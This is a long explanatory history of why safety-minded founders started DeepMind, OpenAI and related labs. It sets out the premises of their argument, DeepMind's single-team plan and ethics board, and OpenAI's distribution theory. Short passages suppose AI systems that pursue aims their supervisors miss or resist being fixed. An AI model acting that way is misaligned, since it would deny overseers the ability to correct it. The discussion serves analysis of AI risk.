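# Why AI labs founded over safety say they must build advanced AI themselves: DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and the splits between them

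## The argument for building a dangerous technology yourself

The founding argument is that somebody will build dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) anyway, so people who take the danger seriously should build it themselves. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic have stated it outright, and versions of it recur in the histories of DeepMind, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, gave one of the shortest versions in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015.

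Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, the year before. Altman proposed a Manhattan Project for AI under Y Combinator, with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world and start-up-style pay for the researchers if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation, and OpenAI launched that December. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and in OpenAI's own posts.

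Altman's email leaves out several steps of the argument. He did not explain what was wrong with Google or why his own group would do better, and he did not discuss whether a second large project would make the first one hurry. He also did not say that AI was dangerous, though wondering how to stop it suggests he thought so, and a month later he told Musk that safety "should be a first-class requirement". Judging the argument requires filling in the missing steps, and a few terms need to be defined first.

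### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 profile for The Economist's magazine 1843, illustrates it with a single program that plays chess, speaks French, understands physics papers and writes novels, whereas each AI system of the time did one such task. Definitions vary between labs. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* cites this definition as evidence that the builders do not agree on what they are building. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone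 on a task for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies.

The definition of AGI matters in practice because founders have tied promises to it. Hodson reported that an agreement between DeepMind and Google gives a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it arrives. Whoever decides what counts as AGI therefore decides when the board takes control.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. By the summer of 2023, Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and Hagy (2023) reported in Fortune that they were racing each other to build superintelligence.

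Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the difficulty to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. Similarly, people who supervise a system more competent than they are may not notice that it is pursuing something they never wanted.

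A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. In the founding argument, a race is a competition in which each developer has a reason to cut safety work to be first. Two companies can compete hard without racing in this sense if neither gains by testing less.

### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs on five premises:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whatever the founders do.
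2. Advanced AI could be catastrophic, and the outcome depends on who builds it.
3. The founders would be more careful than those who would otherwise lead.
4. Being at the frontier lets the founders make AI safer in ways that outsiders cannot.
5. The founders' entry will not speed up or sharpen the race enough to cancel the gain.

Anthropic makes most of this argument in one sentence of *Claude's Constitution*, the document that describes the character and values it wants its AI model Claude to have. The company calls its position "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers less focused on safety. That sentence leaves out the effect of one more lab on the race.

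The argument starts from the premise that the founders could not prevent advanced AI, or delay it for decades, by declining to build it. Amodei writes that the formula for powerful AI is very simple, so if one company does not build it, others will do so "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, he argues, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce a halt on them. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis has sounded similarly doubtful about cooperation between governments. He said in an interview at the Paris AI summit (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025) that rules for AI only work when most nations agree to them, and that the world seemed to find this very difficult. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's communiqué on AI safety.

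Altman wrote that nobody could stop AI, while Amodei goes further and holds that nobody can even slow it substantially. Altman's claim is easier to believe, but it does not justify hurrying, because if the founders' abstention delayed AGI by five years, researchers would have five more years to work on alignment. Even Amodei thinks that denying chips to autocracies could hold them back for a few years, and that democracies could use that time to build more carefully. Anthropic also concedes in its constitution that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. The founding argument is therefore about the best course in a badly coordinated world, and it weakens as evidence grows that coordination is achievable.

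The same premise can also be used cynically. The critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that superintelligence would kill everyone. Their *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes an engineer who expects disaster, reckons that his own choice barely changes the odds, and meanwhile enjoys the money and the company of important people. This engineer and a conscientious founder can both appeal to inevitability, so the other four premises have to distinguish them.

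Danger alone does not do it, because the danger must also vary with the builder. Anthropic's own account of the possibilities is useful here. It divides them into three scenarios:

- In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment, and the company says that the stakes of anything it does are then much lower.
- In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but enough scientific work can prevent it.
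- In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, and so nobody should build it.

A careful builder makes a large difference only in the middle case. In the pessimistic case, a careful lab and a careless one produce the same outcome, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe roughly that this is the case we are in. Anthropic accepts that its job would then be different: to collect evidence that safety techniques do not work and to warn others. This is a fair answer if the company could recognise the pessimistic case in time, but it admits that the signs may be "sudden and hard to spot".

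Outsiders are most skeptical of the claim to be more careful. In Wharton's *The People Behind the Machines*, the journalist Cade Metz says such founders believe that they alone can build AI safely, and that this gives them a reason to race ahead. Beneath that belief he sees ambition, ego and a desire for influence. He and three colleagues had already told the story that way in the New York Times article *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which traced the start of the AI boom to Musk and Larry Page, then chief executive of Google.

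The claim can be true even if the founders' motives are mixed. They need only be better than the people who would lead in their absence, and someone who thinks a technology could kill everyone has a reason to spend on safety that a maker of ordinary products lacks. But the founders are judging both themselves and their competitors. They are also predicting how they will behave years later, when they have investors to repay and staff who did not join because of the original worry.

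Anthropic has made the most detailed case for working at the frontier. It argues that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself against written principles. Researchers also need large models to see how methods change as models grow and, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, to prove it. Renting access to another company's model is not enough, because researchers need their own model to study its internals or retrain it.

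Much of this shows that safety researchers need deep access to the strongest models, but it does not by itself show that they need to found a competitor. They could join an existing lab, or a government could require labs to let them in. Anthropic has further reasons that do call for a company. It argues that an organisation has to learn how to put safety research into real products quickly, and that commercial success brings influence over policy and industry norms. Altman's 2015 argument depended on winning, because he wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first, whereas on Anthropic's account a lab can do good from second or third place.

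A new lab also affects everybody else by hiring scarce talent, showing investors that there is money to make, and giving competitors another rival to beat. If these effects reduce safety more than the lab's own work improves it, the founders have made matters worse, a possibility that economists and philosophers have since modeled. Anthropic acknowledged the problem, writing that it must make "every effort" to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies. It says that it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, and that it generally does not publish work on making models more capable. These are real sacrifices for a young company, but the restraint had a limit, since Anthropic eventually released Claude, giving as its reason that the gap to the public state of the art had narrowed.

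The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold, which can be unlikely even when each one is probable. Suppose, for illustration, that each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and that they were independent. The chance of all five being true would be about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). But the premises are not independent. If others would build powerful AI nearly as fast anyway, one more lab cannot bring it much closer, so strong evidence for inevitability is also some evidence that entry does little harm.

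The founders' bet can be worth taking even if it is more likely to fail than succeed, depending on what happens if they are wrong. The consequences differ a lot depending on which premise is false. If working at the frontier teaches little about safety, the world has gained one more ordinary AI company, but if governments could have delayed AI by a decade, the founders have helped bring about what they feared.

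### Which premises time can settle

The claims about inevitability and the effect on the race are predictions that are hard to test, because no one can observe what would have happened had the founders stayed out. There is indirect evidence, though. If rivals match each new model within months, Amodei's "nearly as fast" looks right for the present. That is weaker evidence about the year a given lab started, when there were fewer rivals and some of today's, founded by people acting on the same belief, did not yet exist. Internal emails and testimony can show whether a competitor's arrival led a company to shorten its tests or release a model earlier than planned.

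The prediction of catastrophe is harder to test. A disaster would confirm it too late to help, and a decade without one would not refute it, since Anthropic itself notes that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. The other half of that premise, that it matters who builds the technology, can already be partly checked by comparing labs at similar levels of capability on how their models behave and what they refuse to release.

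When founders claim they will be more careful than other labs, they are judging themselves, and at first there is almost nothing to test the claim against except their reputation. Founders who foresee this problem usually offer a safeguard, such as a rule, board, legal form or pledge, that they say will keep the lab careful under pressure. Anyone can later check whether the safeguard survived the first time keeping it put the lab at a disadvantage.

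The value of frontier work is probably the easiest part of the argument to examine. It depends on which safety methods came out of the frontier labs, whether researchers with smaller models could have found them, and whether other companies adopted them, since a method used by only one company protects only that company's users.

### The five labs compared

The table lists the founders' fears and safeguards at or soon after each lab's start. OpenAI's board rule was a plan, described in a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published. Anthropic announced its commitment in 2023, two years after its founding.

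| Lab | Founded | Founders' previous employers | Whom they feared would win | Safeguard offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | University College London (Hassabis, Shane Legg) | No named rival; a field of competing teams | Ethics Board, agreed with Google, to control any AGI |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Y Combinator (Altman), Tesla and SpaceX (Musk), Google (Ilya Sutskever) | Google, the owner of DeepMind | Nonprofit form; board consent before releasing technology that could endanger humanity |
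| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | Developers less focused on safety | Commitment to pass capability thresholds only if safety standards can be met |
| xAI | 2023 | Tesla and SpaceX (Musk, formerly also of OpenAI) | OpenAI and Google | A "maximally curious" AI, which Musk expected to value humanity |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI (Sutskever) | No named rival; labs under commercial pressure | No product before a safe superintelligence |

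The dates and most of the careers come from R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga*. DeepMind's entry under fears is partly an inference from *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Sebastian Mallaby's book on the company. The post describes Hassabis as hoping to manage the risk by gathering the best developers in a single team, which suggests that he worried about having several teams. For xAI, Fortune (2023) reported that Musk had wanted OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and later complained about what it had become.

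The safeguards are mostly attempts to convince people that the founders will be careful. They restrict the lab's own conduct or, in Musk's case, describe the temperament he hopes the machine will have. Hardly any of them limit a new lab's effect on its rivals. Safe Superintelligence comes closest, because a company that sells nothing gives competitors less to match. OpenAI did not add a promise directly addressing the race until 2018.

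In the column of fears, OpenAI's founders feared the owner of DeepMind, and Musk later feared OpenAI. Musk and Sutskever each appear in two rows, first as founders of OpenAI and then as founders of separate companies that were supposed to do better.

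## DeepMind and the plan for one careful team, 2009–2014

OpenAI's founders wanted to beat Google, DeepMind's owner, but DeepMind had also started partly from a worry about superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, a London chess prodigy turned video-game designer, began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London in 2005 because he thought he had to understand the brain before he could build AI. Hodson reports that he met Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, there. By later accounts, the two bonded in 2009 over a lecture in which Legg warned about machines more intelligent than people. They founded DeepMind in November 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, whom Hassabis had known since school.

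Much of this history comes from later recollections. The fullest account is Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*. It draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. At least some of those conversations took place after ChatGPT had drawn public attention to the dangers of AI, when Hassabis had reason to emphasize his early caution. Legg's views are easier to date because he published them at the time.

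### Legg's warning

Legg had been thinking about superintelligence for years. His doctoral thesis, Legg (2008), *Machine super intelligence*, studied idealised agents that learn to act as well as possible in environments they know nothing about beforehand. Their performance is a mathematical upper limit for any general-purpose program, and that limit does not depend on human ability. He ended the thesis by discussing the implications of machines that far surpass people.

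Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, described a lecture Legg gave on the subject to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009. Legg's last slide set out what he called the Halloween Scenario for the early 2020s, and Wood thought this part of the talk most deserved attention. It is unclear whether Hassabis heard this lecture or another one.

In a 2011 interview, when DeepMind was already running, Legg estimated a 10 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, assuming no war or other disaster intervened. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity within about a year of reaching that level, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

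Legg also explained in the interview why someone with these beliefs might build AI anyway. Asked whether researchers should learn how to make AI safe before trying to create AGI, he called this a chicken-and-egg problem. He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so they could hardly make one safe in advance. He thought some theory was possible, but that it would be very shaky without "a concrete and grounded understanding of AGI." This is an early form of the claim that people working on the most advanced AI can do safety work that outsiders cannot.

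One reader objected that understanding a design is different from building it, and that researchers could map the possible designs, verify that some were safe, and only then try those out. Legg's position looks stronger in hindsight, because much of today's alignment research consists of experiments on trained models. But researchers might have learned much from experiments on weak systems without anyone aiming at AGI.

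He was also wary of publicity. He said awareness of the risk was too low, but that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might already be panicking in secret and starting an arms race. Anyone who believed this had a reason to start early and work quietly.

### The San Francisco talk and Thiel's money

In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for people who expected machine intelligence to improve itself very quickly once it reached human level. Hodson describes his talk, "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", as technical. Hassabis proposed that programmers imitate the brain's general methods, such as replaying experiences during sleep to draw lessons from them. This was a middle way between writing down the rules of thought by hand, which some researchers had tried, and copying the brain's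 physical networks, which others wanted to do. The DeepMind logo on his opening slide was the company's first public appearance.

He had come mainly to meet Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference. Mallaby told the story at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. Hassabis knew that Thiel played chess, so he talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight and didn't mention his company. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, and Hassabis pitched the company there. Mallaby says that Thiel paid $2 million for half of DeepMind. Hodson says that Thiel contributed £1.4 million of the £2 million the company raised. At the exchange rate of the time, £1.4 million was roughly $2 million.

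According to *Book review*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor. Yudkowsky was already warning about superintelligence, but Thiel had said at the previous year's summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive. He thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline, so he had little reason to want DeepMind to go slowly.

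DeepMind's stated mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. The statement has nothing about danger, but a start-up looking for money might well leave that out.

### One project without rivals

Hassabis's plan for handling the danger of AGI was for one project to build it without rivals. Mallaby calls this a singleton, borrowing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. Mallaby writes that Hassabis did not belong to the Singularity crowd but shared its assumption that a singleton offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined elite scientists working together at a secluded research centre, an image that drew on the Manhattan Project and on *Ender's Game*, a novel about a child prodigy who leads a team of young strategists on a space station and saves the world.

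The plan begins with recruiting most of the best researchers into one project, so that few people remain who could start a second one. The project works in seclusion so that outsiders cannot copy its methods, and it builds up a long lead. When its systems approach human level, the team stops making them more capable and works on making them safe. The lead gives it time to do this before a rival can overtake it.

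If the safety work at the end takes two years, a project with a three-year lead can pause development for all of it and still finish a year ahead. If the lead is only six months, a rival that does not pause will catch up a quarter of the way through the safety work, and the careful team must then cut that work short or let the less careful one go first. A modest lead may therefore add very little safety, and a team has to estimate its lead even though competitors may be hiding their progress.

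The team must also recognize when it is close to building superhuman AI. Legg said in his interview that he did not know how quickly a human-level system would become superhuman, and that it "could be very fast, could be impossible". If the team expected years of warning but got only weeks, it would have too little time to use its lead.

DeepMind came closest to following the plan in recruitment. Hodson thought that hiring and keeping the best researchers early was perhaps its greatest accomplishment, and many of them came from Europe, where Google and Facebook were paying less attention. Secrecy was harder, because DeepMind had to show people what it could do to attract money and recruits. In December 2013, at the largest conference in the field, it demonstrated a program that learned on its own to play Atari video games.

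Even private conversations could create a competitor. Mallaby describes a meeting between Hassabis and Elon Musk, whom Thiel had also funded. Musk said his plan to settle Mars was the most important project in science, because people could go there if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that his AI could build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to do AI too. Mallaby plays the story for laughs and may have polished it, but Musk did invest in DeepMind, try to buy it and then help found OpenAI.

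The Manhattan Project is also a discouraging precedent. Soviet spies obtained its secrets, and its scientists kept working after Germany, the rival they had feared, surrendered in May 1945, testing a bomb that July. Mallaby later recalled Hassabis pointing out that the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction at a pedestrian crossing near DeepMind's first office, and calling the company "the new Manhattan Project". In a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford (2016), Hassabis compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme, which was also a race but made a more comfortable comparison for a public audience.

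The plan alarmed people who did not want to entrust so much power to one group. If it worked, a few scientists and whoever paid them would control the most powerful technology in history, and secrecy would keep outsiders from checking how they used it. Outsiders would also find it hard to enforce a promise to be careful at the end against a group that had no equal. Musk denounced Hassabis as an evil genius, citing a computer game called *Evil Genius* that Hassabis's old studio had made. The game was poor evidence, but the worry about one man's control was common enough that Mallaby called it the classic criticism. He told Axios, in *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), that people find Hassabis "messianic" and so consumed with bringing AI to the world that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Mallaby added that this is normal for successful founders, though few of them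 propose to be the only supplier of something that could kill everyone.

Legg had raised a different objection before DeepMind existed. The forum post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes an essay in which he criticised the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, for apparently believing that only one centrally coordinated effort could produce safe AI. He wrote that "betting on one horse" meant almost certain failure. He preferred a parent organisation that would finance several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team got close to AGI, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

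Legg's scheme addresses the worry that a single project might take the wrong technical approach. It still depends on having no serious competitor outside the organisation, because the parent organisation can slow down only the teams it funds. Both founders also left the most intensive safety work until late, when a lead over competitors would matter most.

### The sale to Google

By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing. Mallaby says Thiel's partners kept asking where the product was, and Hassabis would reply that he was working on the biggest invention in the history of humanity. *Book review* describes Hassabis spending half his time raising money in California and hating it. Hodson, however, wrote in 2019 that DeepMind had plenty of cash and Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games, so he did not need to sell the company. Both accounts can be right if the cash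 covered the existing team but not the salaries and computers that AGI would require.

Musk unintentionally helped to bring in Google by boasting about his small stake in DeepMind to Google's co-founder Larry Page, whose father had studied neural networks. Hassabis negotiated with Google through much of 2013. Mallaby says that Hassabis also had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, to hurry the negotiations along. Zuckerberg told him that AI was amazing and that he wanted to buy the company. An hour later Hassabis praised augmented reality and 3D printing, and Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic about those. Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more, and turned down Facebook's offer although it was higher than Google's.

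Musk then tried to buy DeepMind himself, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity, though Mallaby attributes the attempt to a wish to dominate industry. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis refused because Musk had no serious computing power at the time, while Google had a great deal. Consistent with this, Hassabis said in the 2016 lecture that DeepMind had joined Google "to accelerate our mission". These reasons for choosing Google concern speed and a buyer's seriousness about AI. Reports conflict on which bidder offered DeepMind more autonomy, so it is hard to say whether Hassabis gave up any safety to get the computing power.

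Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014. Press estimates that week put the price at around $500 million, but Mallaby gives £400 million, or $658 million. The plan for one careful team now required the public to trust Google as well as DeepMind. DeepMind's founders did not fully trust Google themselves, so they asked for conditions on the sale.

The ethics board is the better documented of the deal's two main conditions, because reporters wrote about it immediately. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported it on the day of the announcement, and *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (Hustad) also described it as part of the deal. Nobody outside the companies seemed to know what the board would do. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* asked what the condition meant and answered, "No idea".

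Five years later, a person familiar with the deal told Hodson that both sides had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers. The agreement gave the board control over any future AGI and prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. Another source told him that all three founders sat on the board, whose membership was secret. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement. If both sources were right, the founders had gained real protection against their owner, but the public had gained less, because the founders would help supervise their own work and outsiders could not tell who else was on the board.

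The evidence for the reported limit on military use depends more on Hassabis's own account. Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes him as saying that the agreement barred the use of DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* describes a pledge that covered military and weapons uses, and adds that it no longer applies. The two versions differ on intelligence work, and only the text of the agreement could settle whether it was covered.

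Hassabis told Mallaby that he had at first wanted a "trustless" way to ensure safety, one that would not depend on anyone's goodwill. A contract backed by a board comes closer to that than a promise does. But Google still owned the company and paid for its computers, and the founders later spent years negotiating for more independence. The reported terms also restricted only Google. They did nothing to keep other companies from catching up, and DeepMind could slow down at the end only if no other company had caught up. In August 2015 Musk attended a meeting of the new board, held at his company SpaceX, and by December he had helped to start a rival, OpenAI.

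### How much of it was about safety

The three founders wanted different things. Legg has the strongest claim to have acted out of fear, since he warned publicly about the danger before there was any money in it and continued after DeepMind was running. He was also fascinated by AGI for its own sake. His 2009 essay is about how to fund AGI successfully, and it keeps safety research in the background until a team gets close to AGI.

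Suleyman cared more about present-day social problems. His mother was a nurse in Britain's National Health Service. *Book review* contrasts Legg's talk of radical life extension with Suleyman's conversations with nurses, who told him they needed better pagers. He was sceptical of grand claims about superintelligence, yet Mallaby portrays him as the founder keenest to press Google for an ethics and safety board. Such a board could appeal to someone who worried about what a corporation would do with powerful technology, even if they did not expect machines to take over.

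Scientific ambition came first for Hassabis. He was planning a career in AI at 20, long before he met Legg, and in 2010 he was promising advances in science. He later said in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* that he had spent his life on AGI because he was convinced it would be enormously beneficial "if built and deployed responsibly". He would very probably have tried to build it even if he had seen no danger in it.

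The danger did affect how he went about building AI. It gave him a reason to want a single team, and during the sale he used bargaining power to secure the ethics board when he could have used it to ask for more money. The reports from January 2014 show that he had this concern at the time and did not invent it for his biographer. But when he chose a buyer, he put speed ahead of this concern and accepted an owner he did not fully trust to get the computers he needed.

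## OpenAI and the case against a single winner, 2015–2016

Hassabis wanted one careful team to build AGI without rivals. OpenAI's founders thought the danger was any one group having AGI to itself, so they proposed to start a second group and spread the technology widely. Their emails from 2015 and 2016 show how they reached this position and how soon they began to qualify it.

### Altman's plan of June 2015

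On 24 June 2015, a month after he first suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The mission was to create "the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment", because a distributed future seemed safest to him. Seven to ten researchers would start work in a spare building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology, with a board of five: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The board would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when this was not obvious. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all".

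Altman planned to give the researchers shares in Y Combinator's start-ups so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. The person running the team would probably not sit on the board. He left open how much of the work to publish, saying that they would keep discussing it.

Under Altman's plan, the group had to build general AI before anyone else, and a board of five people from the technology industry would then control it. DeepMind's agreement with Google was similar, since it also put a board in control of any AGI. But Altman's board was supposed to use the technology to empower individuals, so anyone who feared concentrated power had to trust its five members to give up their own.

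### The meeting at SpaceX

Musk's friendship with Larry Page broke down that summer. Metz and colleagues report that at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in July, Page predicted that people would merge with intelligent machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best one won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, and Musk later described the insult as "the last straw". A few weeks later, Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers at a Silicon Valley hotel, which Metz and colleagues say led to OpenAI.

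On 14 August DeepMind's ethics board met for the first time, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also attended. According to Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, as quoted in *Book review*, Hassabis had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and they used what they heard about DeepMind's plans "to double-cross him". Mallaby adds that Musk was still bitter about his failed bid for DeepMind the year before, and that for people who believed in a singleton, OpenAI's founding was like the Fall.

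Musk had agreed to Altman's plan seven weeks before the SpaceX meeting, and before the quarrel with Page, so he cannot have got the idea from either event. The meeting may still have made him more determined to compete with DeepMind, if he learned there how far it had got. Evidence of this would appear between 24 June and 20 November, but the published correspondence has a gap between those dates.

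In one respect, the emails make Musk look worse than Mallaby's account does. Musk had already agreed to a plan for a competitor when he hosted DeepMind's safety board at his own company. Hassabis was angry, which suggests that nobody had told him about the plan.

In April 2016, Musk explained why OpenAI was founded when a New York Times reporter asked for his reaction to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called his fears of AI hysterical. Musk wrote that powerful technologies were always double-edged, and that it was wise to be cautious and make sure no one company or person controlled AI. "That is why we created OpenAI", he concluded. He was writing for the press, but the statement matches what he was telling his colleagues in private. Hoffman said in Newcomer's *Reid Hoffman* that his own involvement in AI began years earlier, at a dinner where Musk told him to look into the subject. He said this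 is how he works: "Smart people from my network tell me things, and I go and do things." This account makes Hoffman sound more like a recruit than a conspirator, but it does not address Mallaby's charge about SpaceX. Musk may well have both resented Hassabis and sincerely feared what DeepMind would do.

### The board rule and the launch

On November 20, Altman proposed a Delaware nonprofit. Its board would consist of himself, Musk, two outsiders elected by majority vote, and Ilya Sutskever, the Google researcher they were recruiting. The bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. Musk replied that he objected to the link with Y Combinator and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably work better. He did not comment on the safety rule. OpenAI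 later published his reply to show that he had questioned the nonprofit form from the start.

The rule covered only the release of technology, so the group could build a dangerous system as long as it didn't share it. That might reassure people worried about accidents or misuse, but it would leave a small board in sole control of the kind of system that most worries people concerned about concentrated power. The proposal also gave Sutskever, who became research director, a vote on his own team's work, although in June Altman had wanted to keep whoever ran the team off the board.

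The founders also had to explain themselves to the public, and above all to the researchers they hoped to hire. Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and make people talk about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He thought this was also the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk thought a budget of $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's, so he told Brockman to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. On 8 December he told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

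Musk and Altman exchanged draft openings that day. Both drafts promised to spread AI technology as broadly as possible and warned against concentrating it. The text OpenAI released on 11 December added a qualification, saying that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". That wording appears in the copy in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, posted the same day by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. The announcement on OpenAI's website, OpenAI (2015), now reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Somebody removed "safely" after the launch, for reasons that are not public. The word was the announcement's only explicit limit on distribution, and without it the founders seem to have promised more openness than they did.

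OpenAI also argued in its announcement that because nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, the world needed a leading institution that would put "a good outcome for all" ahead of its own interests. The philosopher Patrick Lin asked who would define the good outcome. He pointed out in *What will it take to build virtuous AI* (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015) that some of OpenAI's backers were known for libertarian views the public might not share, and that removing the profit motive does not stop things from going wrong.

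### How many AIs might keep each other in check

Altman and Musk explained to the journalist Steven Levy why they wanted AI to be widely distributed. The Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes the interview at length. Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering a Dr. Evil who used its work. Altman answered that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop an occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly stronger than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk said that having many AIs was "probably" good, and better still if each one was an extension of some person's will.

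This is a balance-of-power theory of safety. Suppose someone uses an AI to attack a country's power grid. Thousands of other people with AIs of similar strength can use them to trace the attack, repair the damage and shut the attacker out, but nobody can do this if the attacker has the only strong AI. The theory therefore requires the AIs to stay roughly equal, since the others couldn't be used to stop one that pulled far ahead. It also requires that people can control the AIs and that defence works about as well as attack.

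Distributing powerful AI widely makes people safer when many defenders can outweigh one attacker, but it endangers them when a single attack is enough. Suppose each person with a powerful AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it for an attack that nobody can stop, such as releasing an engineered plague. If ten such people act independently, the chance of at least one attack is about 1 per cent. With a thousand, it is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

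Brockman was more guarded than Altman when a fact-checker from Wired asked him about the theory in March 2016. He replied that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check, but that he "wouldn't claim we have all the answers". He said OpenAI would look for the answers and act on them, whatever they turned out to be.

### Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, published his criticism six days after the launch. He thought Levy and the founders were worrying about the wrong villain. If Dr. Evil could reliably control the first superintelligence, he argued, that would already be better than we have any right to expect. He instead imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because he skips the testing. The hope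 had been that the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving him a large enough lead to be careful.

Dr. Good loses that lead if he publishes his work. He may discover how to build a superintelligence and wisely wait to switch it on, but Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch it on anyway. Alexander wrote that open research lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace.

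His objection depends on two assumptions. One is a hard takeoff, in which AI quickly goes from feeble to far beyond human ability. If a system is as smart as a cow in January and is building a ring around the sun in February, many people will never own comparable AIs that could check one another. He thought this plausible because evolution took millions of years to get from cow-like animals to hominids with spears, but hominids took only tens of thousands more to build nuclear weapons. Once researchers understand the basic principles, they may only need to add more simulated neurons.

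Alexander also assumed that powerful AI would be hard to control, so Dr. Good would need as much time as possible. Google can fix Google Maps when it directs drivers over cliffs, as it sometimes has, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist being fixed. Tests on a weak system might also reveal little about how it would behave after becoming superhuman.

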